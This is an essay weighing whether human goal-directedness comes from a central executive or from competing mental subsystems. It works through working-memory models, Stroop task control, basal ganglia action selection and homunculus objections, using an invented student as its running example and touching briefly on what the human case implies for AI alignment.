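# The source of human goal-directedness: a central executive or distributed subsystems

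## The question and the terms it needs

Human goal-directedness is people's capacity to pursue an aim for years, to plan around obstacles they have never met, and to refuse something they want now for the sake of something later. Psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers of mind study it and disagree about where it comes from. On one view, a reflective process in each person makes plans and holds impulses in check. On a rival view, that process does much less than people suppose. Many capable parts of the mind learn and act in their own domains, and their competition produces orderly conduct. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make artificial systems pursue what people intend, have also taken up the dispute, though most of the evidence comes from work on people and animals.

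Ruth, an invented student, is taking a four-year engineering degree. The second year bores her, and in the third she catches glandular fever and misses a set of exams. A contractor she worked for over the summer then offers her a permanent job that pays more than most graduates start on, and a year later he offers it again with more money. She finishes the degree anyway. What in Ruth kept her pursuing it?

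Perhaps she kept the degree in view and stopped herself each time she was tempted to stay in bed or take the contractor's money. Or perhaps she seldom had to stop herself, because she had got used to studying, liked her classmates and dreaded telling her father that she had quit, and together these outweighed the offer. An outside observer would see the same four years either way.

### Terms

*Goal-directed behaviour* is behaviour that a person chooses for its expected outcome and adjusts to reach that outcome when new obstacles appear. (Writers on AI often call it "consequentialist", in a sense unrelated to the ethical theory.) We can therefore test whether behaviour is goal-directed by seeing how it responds to a new obstacle. After illness makes Ruth miss her exams, she asks for a deferral, borrows notes and sits the papers in August. If she had only been following a fixed routine of lectures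 and revision, she would have stopped when she fell ill.

Passing the test once proves little, because the agent may be repeating something it did before. In *Context dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished dialogue about AI with mattmacdermott, Gillen sets two conditions for what he calls "robust planning". An observer has to know enough of the agent's history to rule out such repetition, and has to see the agent get past a diverse array of new obstacles. Ruth's deferral is weak evidence by that standard, since the procedure is probably in the student handbook and she may have watched a flatmate use it. Getting past a dull year, an illness and a job offer within one degree is better evidence.

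Much of what Ruth does on an ordinary day would fail the test. A *habit* is a response that a situation triggers because the response brought reward there before, regardless of what its outcome is worth now. Drummond and Niv (2024) give the example of people who have moved house and can plan a new route home from work, but may take the turn to the old address if they are chatting to a friend. On their account, habits can still be sensible, since someone walking home by habit turns left at the correct intersection, and the habit formed because the route kept working. Ruth may take her nine o'clock seat in the library purely out of habit, and that habit may serve her degree well until the week the library closes.

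The line between the two is less clear than the definitions suggest. The essay *Steering subsystems* distinguishes three ways people steer their behavior. They repeat what has brought rewards in similar contexts, look a few moves ahead and take the action whose predicted result they value most, or pick an explicit goal, such as founding a business, and work backwards to subgoals. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) emphasizes something like the third. On its account, people mostly picture a state of the world and select actions likely to bring it about, rather than comparing the predicted results of the actions available to them.

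But habit can come to look like planning. *Steering subsystems* concedes that a person who opens the fridge whenever he passes it will, with enough experience, stop doing so when he is full. He needs no foresight for this, because he has learned that a full stomach makes the trip unrewarding. Gillen and mattmacdermott disagree on this point. Gillen counts any process that gets past diverse new obstacles as a planning process, however messy its internal workings. mattmacdermott replies that robust planning is a property of behaviour, and that it is much less clear whether it requires a distinct kind of thinking. The same doubt applies to Ruth, so we cannot tell from her record alone what produced it.

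*Coherence* is the degree to which a person's choices across time and situations serve the same aims and do not undo one another. If Ruth took so many night shifts to pay for her textbooks that she slept through the lectures, her choices would undo one another. Coherence differs from competence, since a mediocre student who finishes a degree makes more coherent choices than a brilliant one who starts three and drops them all.

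People also treat coherence as an obligation. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that the self-blame people feel after botching a plan reflects a need to abide by norms of consistency, coherence and stability (Stanford News, 2018). That seems right about the feeling, but it doesn't settle what makes people's behavior coherent. Ruth's guilt over a missed lecture is evidence that she accepts the norm, but we can infer little from it about what gets her to the next one.

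It is easy to overstate how coherent people's goals are. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) lists reasons for doubt: people do not seem to optimise very strongly for anything except perhaps basic needs such as food and water, they often do not know what they want from life, they act against the values they profess, and a conversation or a book can change those values. Ruth is a favourable example because she finished what she started, but she may never get round to other things, such as answering her letters.

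A *drive* is a built-in or early-learned source of motivation, such as hunger, fear or the wish for status. Drives usually don't specify how to satisfy them. *Willpower, Human and Machine* gives the example of its author's hunger, which came from evolution, though he worked out for himself that he could satisfy it by opening the fridge and eating a slice of cheese. Drives can also pull in more than one direction, and not only toward temptations. Ruth's wish for status makes both the contractor's salary and the title of engineer attractive.

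*To what degree do we have goals*, from the discussion forum LessWrong, proposes a test with imaginary buttons for telling an aim from a passing urge. A dieter wants to eat the cookie in front of him. If the cookie were taken away, he would have no urge to press a button that teleported one into his stomach, but he would gladly press a button that deleted the craving. A boy who wants to be an astronaut would press a button that made him one and avoid a button that removed the wish. Ruth's wish to graduate presumably behaves like the boy's, and her wish to stay in bed like the dieter's. One reader of the essay made the good objection that many urges are unwelcome only because of their timing. His own wish to browse a website was a nuisance before a job interview but welcome after it. Ruth's wish to sleep late is likewise a problem in exam week but not in July.

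The *executive* is the limited-capacity process that holds a goal in mind, plans how to reach it and biases other processes towards it. Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013) base their account of mental effort on the premise that executive mechanisms can serve only a few tasks at once, so using them for one task makes them less available for others. When Ruth drafts her letter to the exams office, for example, she is not also revising fluid mechanics. The definition does not equate the executive with consciousness, and there is some reason to distinguish the two. *Willpower, Human and Machine* points out that a person can be fully aware of a desire to binge on crisps while trying to resist it.

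A *subsystem* is a part of the mind that perceives, values, predicts or acts in its own domain without step-by-step direction from the executive. One subsystem lets Ruth hear irritation in a lecturer's voice and save her question for later. Another produces the dread that makes her open her notes a week before the exam, though she hasn't decided to start studying.

An *override* is the executive's prevention of an action that a drive or habit would otherwise have produced. If Ruth has typed her acceptance to the contractor, then thinks of the degree and deletes the message, that is an override. If she read the offer, felt briefly interested and went back to work, there may have been no override, because she may never have been close to accepting.

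### Two hypotheses

The *executive hypothesis* is that human coherence comes mainly from the executive and its power to override drives. The *subsystem hypothesis* is that coherence comes mainly from capable subsystems and how they compete and combine. Proponents of both accept that people plan and have drives.

*Willpower, Human and Machine* gives a familiar version of the first idea, in which "I" am the planning module of my mind. I make long-term plans and then fight against lower-level instincts. Which side wins depends on some hard-coded rules and on which side has been more successfully reinforced in the past. This account is offered only as a best guess. If past reward helps decide the outcome, some of the planner's wins depend on a learning process that it does not run. A supporter of the subsystem hypothesis could therefore accept a fair amount of this account.

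For the second idea, *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* sets out when a mind made of many parts acts as one. (Akrasia means acting against one's own better judgement.) On this account, people change their behaviour for the better when the mind as a whole assigns a high enough probability to the new behaviour being better, no heavily weighted part blocks it as bad, and they have enough slack in their lives to try it. Ruth would have turned the contractor down because no heavily weighted part of her was convinced that staying was a mistake. Planning may have influenced those probabilities, but the account does not require a planner that overpowers the other parts.

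The two hypotheses make different predictions about altered versions of Ruth. If she had the same friends, fears, pride and routines but a much weaker executive, the executive hypothesis implies that she would probably take the job, or never recover from the missed exams, while the subsystem hypothesis implies that she would graduate, perhaps a year late. If she instead had a strong executive but no study habits, no dread of her father's reaction and no pleasure in her classmates' company, the executive hypothesis implies that she would still graduate, and the subsystem hypothesis that she would have left by the second winter.

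"Mainly" also needs defining. Nearly all the hours Ruth spent on her degree were routine, but most of the moments when she could have lost it came with her illness and the two offers. The answer therefore depends partly on how much more a hard moment should count than an easy one.

Earlier forum arguments came close to this question but were often about which part of a person deserves to have its wishes respected. *To what degree do we have goals* sides with the conscious mind and sees no point in negotiating with the unconscious, which it describes as having tendencies but no preferences. It reports that Robin Hanson, among others, thought this biased and wanted a fair compromise. *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* supposes that three valuation systems in the brain conflict, that all of them contribute to choice, and that on reflection people would reject the output of two. Which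 part of a person to endorse is a separate question from which part produces goal-directed behavior. For example, Ruth could endorse every decision her executive makes even if it was her habits that got her through her degree.

The second question matters in practice to alignment theorists because, for most of their field's history, humans were the only example of general intelligence anyone could study. Whatever makes humans pursue goals therefore bears on what would make a machine do so. Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, argue that hard tasks such as novel science require overcoming novel and diverse obstacles, and that any AI able to do them will be well described as acting to achieve goals. Both those who find this alarming and those who do not appeal to the human case. *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard"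 discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* describes one camp that expects powerful AIs to be ruthless consequentialists and another that replies that humans, and today's language models, plainly can behave otherwise. The first camp gains some support if human competence depends on a planner that overrides everything else, and the second gains some if that competence comes from many subsystems.

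### Three readings of "source"

The question itself may be flawed. *Intro to brain like AGI safety 6 big picture of motivation* divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers, and argues that they are better understood as two interlocking gears in one machine than as rival agents. If planning and drives work together this way, asking which of them produces coherence may be like asking how much of a field's area is due to its length. That has no answer for a single field, but a difference in area between two fields can be due to length alone.

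So "the source of coherence" has to mean the source of some difference, and three differences are in play.

One comparison is between humans and other apes. Chimpanzees feel hunger and fear and have some interest in rank, but they do not plan careers. The explanation for this difference must be something that humans have and chimpanzees lack or have much less of. The executive is an obvious candidate, but so are language and the ability to learn from others. Ruth's university also supplied a good part of her plan, through its timetable and August resits.

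Another difference is between people who persist and people who don't. Ruth's flatmate also has an executive, and he left in the second year, so having one cannot explain the difference, although its strength might. Foxall (2016), in *Metacognitive Control of Categorial Neurobehavioral Decision Systems*, describes a model of how steeply people discount the future, that is, how fast a reward loses value for them the further away it is in time. Its two terms are an impulsive system in the limbic and paralimbic regions, which may be relatively overactive, and an executive system in the prefrontal cortex, which may be relatively underactive. On this model, the flatmate could have as good an executive as Ruth's but a stronger pull towards money now, so steep discounting alone does not show which system is responsible.

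The third difference is between one person's coherent hours and their other hours. Ruth works well on Tuesday and wastes Thursday, with the same brain and the same upbringing. Readers of the forum post *Managed vs unmanaged agency* share similar examples. One quotes a story from another post, whose narrator was trying to save money and felt tempted to buy a pizza very quickly, so as not to notice that it would cost anything. Another describes bedtime as a vote in which some voters want sleep because they are tired, some because tomorrow needs to go well, and some resist it because it brings tomorrow closer. An explanation of this difference has to cite something that changes within the week, such as tiredness, a distraction or what is within reach.

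The three questions can have different answers. Perhaps a larger executive separates humans from chimpanzees, inherited differences in the strength of drives separate Ruth from her flatmate, and Ruth's good and bad days depend mostly on whether she left her phone at home. So without further argument, we can't use a finding about apes to explain why Ruth differs from her flatmate, or a finding about which people persist to explain why Ruth persists on some days and not others.

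## The case for a central executive

The idea of a mental executive came from laboratory work on tasks that take seconds. In 1974 the psychologists Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed a model of *working memory*, the system that keeps a few items available while a person uses them. Their model has one store for sounds, another for images and locations, and a *central executive* that coordinates the two, divides attention between tasks and retrieves material from long-term memory. When someone multiplies 17 by 24 mentally, they may silently repeat 340, the product of 17 and 20, while the executive shifts their attention to multiplying 17 by 4.

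*Working Memory in the Prefrontal Cortex* gives the 1974 definition of working memory as the temporary storage and manipulation of information for tasks such as reasoning and understanding language. This definition doesn't require a goal that outlasts the task. The paper also gives a later definition, by Baddeley and Robert Logie (1999), that adds forming goals and acting on them, and the executive hypothesis depends on that addition.

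In *The Central Executive System*, the philosopher Denis Buehler concedes that for decades the executive was mostly a placeholder for things that needed explaining, but he thinks psychologists have since given it definite content. His example is a person adding 123,145 and 224,187 in front of the neon signs on Hollywood Boulevard. She has to *switch* to the sum from whatever she was doing, *maintain* the numbers and the carried digits in memory, and *inhibit* the impulse to read the signs. Buehler considers switching, maintenance and inhibition the basic executive functions.

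Akira Miyake and colleagues (2000) tested whether shifting between tasks, updating working memory and inhibition are distinct abilities. They chose three simple tasks for each function and reasoned that if inhibition is one ability, people who are good at one inhibition task should tend to be good at the other two. The scores fit this pattern, and the three functions were distinguishable. Naomi Friedman and Miyake later found that inhibition is not a single ability, as earlier researchers had assumed. Suppressing a dominant response and ignoring a distraction were closely related, but neither was related to resisting information that is no longer relevant. Claims about the executive can therefore be tested and refuted. The tasks are simple, though. One requires people to look away from a flash of light, and skill at that may reveal little about the ability to turn down a salary.

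### Schemas and a supervisor

In 1980, Donald Norman and Tim Shallice proposed a theory that ties the executive more closely to action. Its basic unit is the *schema*, a learned sequence of thought or action such as making tea.

1. What she sees activates several schemas at once. The kettle activates making tea, and the dirty plates activate washing up.
2. The schemas inhibit one another, so she does not try to fill the kettle and scrub a pan with the same hand.
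3. The schema with the most activation passes a threshold and runs. Compatible schemas can run together, which is how she can talk to her flatmate while she makes the tea.
4. Sometimes the strongest schema is the wrong one, or no schema fits. A *supervisory attentional system* then adds activation to some schemas and reduces it in others, and the contest continues with the odds changed.

Norman and Shallice call the routine contest *contention scheduling*. It is fast and takes little attention, while supervision is slow and deliberate. They thought people needed supervision to plan, correct errors, handle new or dangerous situations, and overcome a strong habit or a temptation. If no existing schema will do, the supervisor can put together a new one, but this takes seconds, which may be why people without a practiced drill sometimes freeze in an emergency.

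The theory also explains a familiar kind of slip. Ruth sets out for the swimming pool, thinks about something else on the way and arrives at the library. Her usual street activated the schema for walking to the library most strongly, and without supervision that schema ran to completion.

Baddeley later adopted the supervisory system as his account of the central executive. The system influences action only by changing the weights in a competition among schemas, so it has less control than the word "executive" suggests. Most of Ruth's Saturday would go ahead without it, and a supporter of the subsystem hypothesis could accept nearly all of the model. The model supports the executive hypothesis only if the situations that need supervision also determine whether people reach their aims. Norman and Shallice's list of those situations makes this plausible, because it covers illness (as novelty)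 and job offers (as temptation) but not making tea.

### How a held goal changes the outcome

Norman and Shallice described what supervision does but said little about how the brain could do it. Miller and Cohen (2001) proposed an answer in *An integrative theory of prefrontal cortex function*. On their account, cells in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, maintain a pattern of activity that represents a goal and the means to achieve it. These cells send bias signals to other parts of the brain, steering activity along the pathways the task needs.

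One illustration is the Stroop task, in which people see a colour word and have to name the colour of its ink. The task is hard when the word RED appears in green ink, because "red" comes to mind first. Literate adults have had far more practice at reading words than at naming ink colours.

Suppose, with numbers invented purely for illustration, that the printed word sends 8 units of activation to the response "red" and the ink sends 5 units to the response "green". Each response also loses half of what its rival receives. With no goal in play, "red" ends up at 8 − 2.5 = 5.5 and "green" at 5 − 4 = 1, so the person reads the word aloud. The goal "name the ink" adds further units to the colour pathway:

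| Units the goal adds to the colour pathway | "Red" | "Green" | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 1 | "red" |
| 2 (a goal the person has half forgotten) | 4.5 | 3 | "red" |
| 6 | 2.5 | 7 | "green" |

In this toy version, the person makes a mistake unless the goal adds more than 3 units. Reading the word needs no help from the goal, which fits with people finding it much easier. LibreTexts' *Top down Cognitive Control from Sustained PFC Firing* describes the original computer model, in which Cohen and colleagues (1990) produced the difference between reading and colour naming just by training the model more on reading.

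The goal never acts on the reading pathway. Instead, "green" becomes strong enough to suppress "red". This still counts as an override, since the habit would otherwise have produced the response, but it requires only that the goal stay active, not a veto. If Ruth's self-control works this way, she may give in on a bad evening because she fails to keep the exam in mind, rather than because she lacks the power to resist the sofa.

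Buehler reviews evidence that the prefrontal cortex controls other brain areas and isn't just active at the same time. When people watched a display in order to memorise it, activity was higher in both the prefrontal cortex and the areas processing the display than during passive viewing. Cooling the prefrontal cortex, which temporarily disables it, increased the brain's responses to sensory stimulation in cats. In monkeys, it reduced activity in a visual area, and the animals remembered less. The philosopher Catherine Stinson objects that although the prefrontal cortex has the wiring a controller would need, this shows that it is the controller only if we already had reason to think the brain contains one. Buehler replies that behavioural experiments such as Miyake's had supplied that reason. He seems right, and the cooling experiments are better evidence than the wiring because they show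 how changing one area affects another.

In *The Will*, which summarizes part of his 2025 book on the explanation of action, Carruthers applies the same mechanism to temptation. In his example, a student has to study for a test but wants to play a video game. Once the student remembers the goal, it directs attention and memory towards studying, such as where the textbook is, and activates the matching movements, which weakens competing thoughts and movements. Carruthers cites studies in which self-control improves as the prefrontal cortex matures through adolescence. He thinks this only partly vindicates willpower, because he attributes much of what people call willpower to skill at arranging their situation.

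### Whose goal is it?

The experimenter supplies the goal in a Stroop experiment, but Ruth had to set her own, so a full account of her executive should also cover how she did that.

The psychologist Keith Stanovich divides deliberate thought into two levels. The *algorithmic mind* suppresses responses and simulates alternatives, and intelligence tests mostly measure how well it does so. The *reflective mind* consists of a person's goals, beliefs and habits of thought, such as a readiness to look for reasons against one's own opinion. It determines whether the person starts to override a response. Below both is an *autonomous mind* of fast processes that run whenever something triggers them. Stanovich uses this division to explain why intelligent people do foolish things. They could have worked out the better answer, but nothing prompted them to try. He adds that laboratory tests of executive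 function mostly measure the algorithmic mind, because the examiner sets the goal. Ruth's flatmate might match her on every such test without ever having asked himself whether leaving would get him what he wanted.

Theories that divide fast from deliberate thought have drawn heavy criticism. Zina Ward, in Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, cites the complaint that the supposed marks of each kind do not always occur together, since a process can be automatic without being fast or unconscious. Stanovich can answer this objection because he defines fast processes by their autonomy alone and treats the other marks as rough correlates. But almost any theory would accept that Ruth acted because of her goals and beliefs, so his theory needs to explain how the reflective mind works before it can count as a rival to explanations based on subsystems.

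Buehler asks what makes an action the person's own. He writes that when people reach for something or solve a problem, the executive system holds a representation of the goal and biases other systems in its favour, and he suggests that executive functioning might therefore help realise the human capacity to act. Elsewhere he argues more strongly that the executive system constitutes a person's guidance of action. If so, when a student works towards a degree, the system's activity is her own guidance of the work and not a substitute for it. This is an attractive account of agency, but it doesn't yet explain why a person's actions cohere over time, since a man who starts three degrees and drops them all still guides his hand each time he fills in an enrolment form.

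Chandra Sripada, another contributor to the Brains Blog roundtable, defends a separate faculty of will. Many philosophers picture temptation as a conflict between two parties, which he calls Judgment and Appetite. Sripada adds a third, the Will, which is independent of both. It usually follows Judgment but need not, and it can restrain Appetite by directing attention and inhibiting responses. Suppose Ruth judges that she should revise but wants to stay in bed. Her Will could restrain that desire but doesn't, so she stays in bed. Sripada thinks only a theory with a Will can describe this as weakness. If her Will had tried to restrain the desire and failed, she would have been acting under compulsion.

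Sripada also thinks scientists have already found the Will, under the name of cognitive control, in thousands of studies of tasks like the Stroop. His case for this is better than his case that weakness requires a Will. In the same roundtable, Julia Haas explains a well-known example of weakness without appealing to a Will. A man in bed remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth, judges that it would be better to stay where he is, and gets up and brushes them anyway. On Haas's account, a habit took over because it had proved reliable in the past. Sripada could say that this differs from knowingly giving in, and perhaps it does, but he would still need to show that ordinary temptation involves knowingly giving in.

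His account of how the Will decides raises a further difficulty. He draws on a theory in which the brain continually estimates whether exerting control is worth the effort, and he accepts that these calculations run outside awareness. This explains well how Ruth's decision can depart from her judgment, but it also means that whether she controls herself depends on a calculation she neither performs deliberately nor notices. Supporters of the subsystem hypothesis could use this point in their favor.

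In *Willpower, Human and Machine*, Scott Alexander conjectures that the "I" is the planning module, and he suggests how such a module might arise. He imagines an AI system that first learns reflexes for its task, then develops a planner on top of them through training. The planner is at first worse than the reflexes at most things, so the system has to learn when to rely on it, and should rarely do so early on. Alexander infers that AIs might suffer from weakness of will as people do. His account of people remains a guess, and he is unsure whether the planner is the same thing as the global workspace, a proposed system that makes one piece of information at a time available to the whole brain.

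The feeling of being the planner is weak evidence for a central executive. *The Contribution of Prefrontal Executive Processes to Creating a Sense of Self* roughly equates the self with the executive processes, but it discusses Francis Crick and Christof Koch's proposal that people are never directly aware of those processes, only of the images and inner speech they produce. If the proposal is right, Ruth hears "I must finish this problem sheet" in her head and thinks she has witnessed the planning, when she has witnessed only its result.

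### The argument from short-sighted drives

One argument supports all these theories and does not depend on their details. A drive responds mainly to what is present or close, and it concerns one kind of thing. An exam on Thursday does not make Ruth less hungry. Over the four years of her degree, she makes thousands of choices about sleep, money, friends and work. Something has to connect these choices to the degree if they are to serve it, and no drive covers them all. The drives might by chance produce the right choices for a while, but their strengths change with the time of day and her surroundings. So Ruth needs something that represents the degree even when nothing around her reminds her of it, and that can override a drive that conflicts with it.

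Neuroscience provides some support for a division of this kind. Buschman (2014) describes two systems that learn which actions lead to which outcomes. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, quickly learn simple, fixed behaviour. The prefrontal cortex learns more slowly but can learn behaviour directed at abstract or long-term goals. In his model, the two work together in repeated cycles, which lets a person move towards a goal even in a new situation.

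The premise that drives are short-sighted needs qualifying. Ruth's wish for status concerns what people will think of her at forty, and her dread of her father's disappointment concerns a conversation that hasn't happened. A defender of the executive can answer that these drives are about the future only because Ruth imagines it. She feels the dread because she pictures her father's face. That reply is fair if the executive does the picturing, but the argument doesn't establish that it does.

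The argument for a central executive is strongest when the obstacle is new. Years of praise and routine could have aligned Ruth's drives so well that on ordinary days they served her degree without luck or much supervision. But none of those drives had had a chance to adapt to glandular fever in exam season. To get from realizing she had missed her exams to writing a letter asking for a deferral, she had to keep the degree in mind while she couldn't pursue it in her usual ways.

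Long-term goals also pose a problem for a central executive. In *Computational Neuroscientific Models of Working Memory*, Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly treat sustained firing in the prefrontal cortex as what allows a goal to direct thought until the person achieves it. Yet Ruth sleeps every night, and no pattern of firing could plausibly maintain her goal of getting a degree from one September to the next. She has to store the goal in long-term memory and retrieve it at the right moments. Carruthers relies on memory in this way, so the executive needs something to bring the goal back, often a timetable on the wall or a classmate asking about the coursework. A strong executive would then explain what Ruth does once she has remembered the degree better than it explains why she remembered it on a particular day.

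### Who controls the controller?

The oldest objection to a central executive is that it explains nothing. If a person plans because there is a planner in her head, we still have to explain how that planner plans, and adding a second planner inside the first doesn't help. Philosophers call such an inner agent a *homunculus*, or little man. Daniel Dennett wrote that the problem remains until someone breaks the executive down into parts that are plainly unconscious and work without supervision. *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior Change* (2014) argues that theories with such an agent may tell us what a person controls but not how. Even O'Reilly (2003), who models the executive, described it as a homunculus "whose magical and unexplained powers make the frontal cortex smart".

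Buehler partly answers the objection that a central executive would be a little person inside the head. Buehler argues that the executive keeps the numbers in memory and the distractions out while a person does a sum, but doesn't do sums or reach conclusions itself. Because it lacks the abilities we want to explain, it is not a little person. *Free will and epistemology* (Lockie, 2018) adds that executive processes act on one another. For example, someone can attend to how she is checking for errors, and can also check for errors in how she is directing her attention. If processes can control one another in this way, none has to control all the others. But neither answer explains how the executive comes to keep the right things in memory.

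Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly (2006), in *Banishing the Homunculus*, try to explain that with a computer model of the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia. Their main example is a task where digits and letters appear one at a time. If the last digit was a 1, the person must press the right-hand button whenever an A is followed by an X. If it was a 2, they must press it whenever a B is followed by a Y. They press the left-hand button for everything else. The person therefore has to remember the last digit, sometimes through a long run of letters, while constantly updating their memory of the previous letter.

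Keeping information and replacing it make opposite demands on a memory. Hazy and colleagues address this by dividing the model's prefrontal cortex into small groups of cells, each with its own gate, which the basal ganglia can open. In the sequence 1, C, A, X, the 1 opens a gate and enters one group of cells, and the gate then closes. The C opens no gate, so its trace fades. The A enters a different group, so it doesn't disturb the 1. When the X arrives, it combines with the stored 1 and A to trigger a press of the right-hand button.

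The model learns by trial and error when to open each gate. If its designers had specified this, they would have reintroduced the homunculus. At first the model stores a 1 only by chance. If that leads to a correct response and a reward, a signal modelled on the brain chemical dopamine strengthens the connections that opened the gate. After many trials the signal comes when the 1 appears, well before the reward. The model then stores the 1 because doing so has led to rewards, without any part of it understanding the task.

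Some evidence from people fits the model. Parkinson's disease lowers dopamine and, as the model predicted, the researchers found that patients off their medication learned more from bad outcomes, while patients on it learned more from good ones. In another experiment, they gave healthy volunteers a low dose of haloperidol, which they argue increases bursts of dopamine. The volunteers got better at storing relevant letters but then had trouble ignoring the same letters once these became distractions. This result bears more directly on the gates, because a gate that reward has trained to open for a letter should be slow to stop opening for it. But in these tasks success comes within seconds and an experimenter decides what counts as success, whereas Ruth waited four years for hers.

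If the model is roughly right, the executive is possible without a homunculus, but its defenders have to give up the idea that it is a separate module. In Hazy and colleagues' account, control emerges when the prefrontal cortex, the basal ganglia and the rest of the brain interact. O'Reilly, Munakata and colleagues, in *Executive Function*, add that the brain seems to reinforce mental actions, such as storing an item or starting a plan, through much the same dopamine learning that trains movements. The executive therefore consists of parts that are each no more sophisticated than a habit and that have learned from past reward what to keep in memory.

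In people, reward starts with drives. Ruth can keep an exam in mind through a dull evening partly because, at fourteen, doing so brought her good marks and her father's approval. Her executive may well refuse the contractor's money for the sake of the degree, but it would have learned to do so from the satisfaction of other drives. This reply to the homunculus objection therefore undercuts any version of the executive hypothesis in which the planner is independent of the drives.

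## The case for distributed subsystems

If reward trains the executive much as it trains habits, the mind may not need one part in charge of the others. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, argued for something close to this in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He described the mind as many small processes, which he called agents, none of them intelligent on its own. When a child builds a tower of blocks, different agents find, grasp and put down each block, and the agent for building does little except switch them on.

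*Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* also quotes Minsky's account of self-control. Minsky was getting sleepy over a problem when he imagined that a rival, Professor Challenger, was about to solve it. Challenger was not interested in that kind of problem, but anger at the thought kept Minsky working for a while. In his terms, his agency for Work had used Anger to hold off Sleep. He thought that people who could simply switch off tiredness, hunger or pain would soon wear out or starve, and that evolution had therefore removed direct control, so people have to find indirect methods, often through fantasy. This account rests on an anecdote and an evolutionary story, and a supporter of the executive hypothesis would ask what thought of Challenger in the first place. Minsky thought most of these tricks run unconsciously.

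At about the same time, the roboticist Rodney Brooks was building machines on similar lines. The lowest layer of one early robot kept it from hitting things, a second made it wander, and a third made it head for distant parts of the room. Each layer linked sensors to motors, and a higher layer could replace signals in a lower one. A later robot from his laboratory, Herbert, roamed the offices at MIT collecting empty drink cans, though no part of it contained a plan for fetching a can. Its arm started to reach when its wheels stopped turning, and its hand closed when something came between the fingers.

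Herbert shows that a machine can do something that looks purposeful without a central planner, but not that the same approach could sustain a long-term human goal such as finishing a degree. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh raised this doubt in the title of his 1991 paper, "Today the earwig, tomorrow man?" Brooks's team had decided in advance which layer should take priority, so much of the robot's sensible behavior came from their planning. Herbert could steer around a chair it had never encountered, but it would have kept collecting cans after people no longer wanted them collected.

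### Choosing between bids

An animal has many subsystems but only one body, so something has to select which subsystem controls it. In 1999 Peter Redgrave, Tony Prescott and Kevin Gurney compared two ways of doing this. If every subsystem directly inhibits every other, *n* subsystems need *n*(*n* − 1) connections, or 380 for twenty subsystems. If each instead has one connection to a shared switch and one back, they need only 2*n*, or 40. Adding a twenty-first subsystem would take 40 more connections in the first design and 2 in the second. Redgrave and his colleagues proposed that vertebrates use the second design, with the basal ganglia as the switch.

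The switch works by releasing actions. Cells at the output of the basal ganglia fire constantly and inhibit the areas that produce movement, so every action is blocked by default. Each subsystem sends the basal ganglia a *bid*, a signal whose strength reflects how urgent its action is. The bid reduces the inhibition on that subsystem's own action. Together, the bids also raise the inhibition on every action, which makes it harder for two actions to start at once.

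Suppose, using invented numbers, that every action starts with 4 units of inhibition. The bids add half their total to the inhibition of every action, and each bid subtracts twice its strength from the inhibition of the action it supports. An action starts when its inhibition falls below zero. On an ordinary evening, Ruth's subsystems send a bid of 6 for opening her notes, 4 for picking up her phone and 2 for going to bed. These total 12, so each action has 4 + 6 = 10 units of inhibition before its own bid is subtracted. The inhibition on opening the notes falls to 10 − 12 = −2, so she opens them.

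| Ruth's evening | Bids (notes, phone, bed) | Inhibition left (notes, phone, bed) | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6, 4, 2 | −2, 2, 6 | opens her notes |
| Feverish | 6, 4, 9 | 1.5, 5.5, −4.5 | goes to bed |
| After the exams | 3, 4, 2 | 2.5, 0.5, 4.5 | nothing yet |

On the feverish evening, the bid for the notes is as strong as before, but it loses because the bid for bed has risen. No part of the model has judged that rest matters more than revision. The real circuit also has loops that weaken the losing subsystems. *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* explains this with the example of a man eating in Jurassic Park. While he eats in peace, the bids from his hunger inhibit his threat system. When velociraptors come through the window, the threat system's bid surges and inhibits eating instead.

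Basal ganglia of this kind are central in the sense that every bid passes through them. But they don't count as an executive, because they compare the strengths of signals and don't represent what the actions are for. The design still allows an executive to be one of the bidders, or even the one that usually wins. The model resembles Norman and Shallice's contest among schemas, without the supervisor. Lampreys, whose ancestors split from ours some 500 million years ago, have basal ganglia built on much the same plan, so whatever makes people more coherent than lampreys must lie in the systems that send the bids.

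### Control without a controller

The psychologists Stephen Monsell and Jon Driver summed up one response to the homunculus problem: "Dissolve, deconstruct, or fractionate, the executive! Let a hundred idiots flourish!" (quoted in *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior Change*). *A Working Memory System With Distributed Executive Control* takes this approach, replacing Baddeley's central executive with three interacting components.

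Eisenreich, Akaishi and Hayden (2017) suggest in *Control without Controllers* that the same large population of distributed units may handle both control and ordinary mental processing, with control emerging from simple rules about how the units interact. They say most researchers instead assume that the brain has separate modules for control, because control seems different in kind from ordinary processing. They draw parallels with social animals, including insects.

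A honeybee swarm looking for a nest site is a good example of a distributed system. Scouts inspect holes in trees, and each dances when she returns, longer if the hole was good. Other bees follow the dance, visit the hole and dance for it in turn. Scouts also butt bees that are dancing for rival sites, which makes them stop sooner. Once a few dozen scouts have gathered at one hole, they rouse the swarm and it leaves. The swarm usually picks the best site available, though most scouts have seen only one.

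However, the bees all suffer if the swarm settles in a damp hole, so their interests barely conflict. Ruth's subsystems conflict more, because satisfying her hunger does nothing for her degree. A swarm also has to choose only once. The analogy shows that many simple units can weigh options together, but not that they would keep to a choice that most of them later had reason to abandon.

Neuroscientists have not settled whether the brain has one controller, many or none. Badre, in *Brain Networks for Cognitive Control*, describes this as one of the field's oldest open questions. Zink, Lenartowicz and Markett (2021), in *A new era for executive function research*, write that efforts to locate control in particular brain regions have not led to a breakthrough. Zhou, Ochsner, Bassett and colleagues (2025), in *Neural dynamics of cognitive control*, add that definitions of control are mixed with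 cultural ideas about power, morality and rationality. That is a reason to distrust the word "executive", but a central controller could exist even if the name is misleading.

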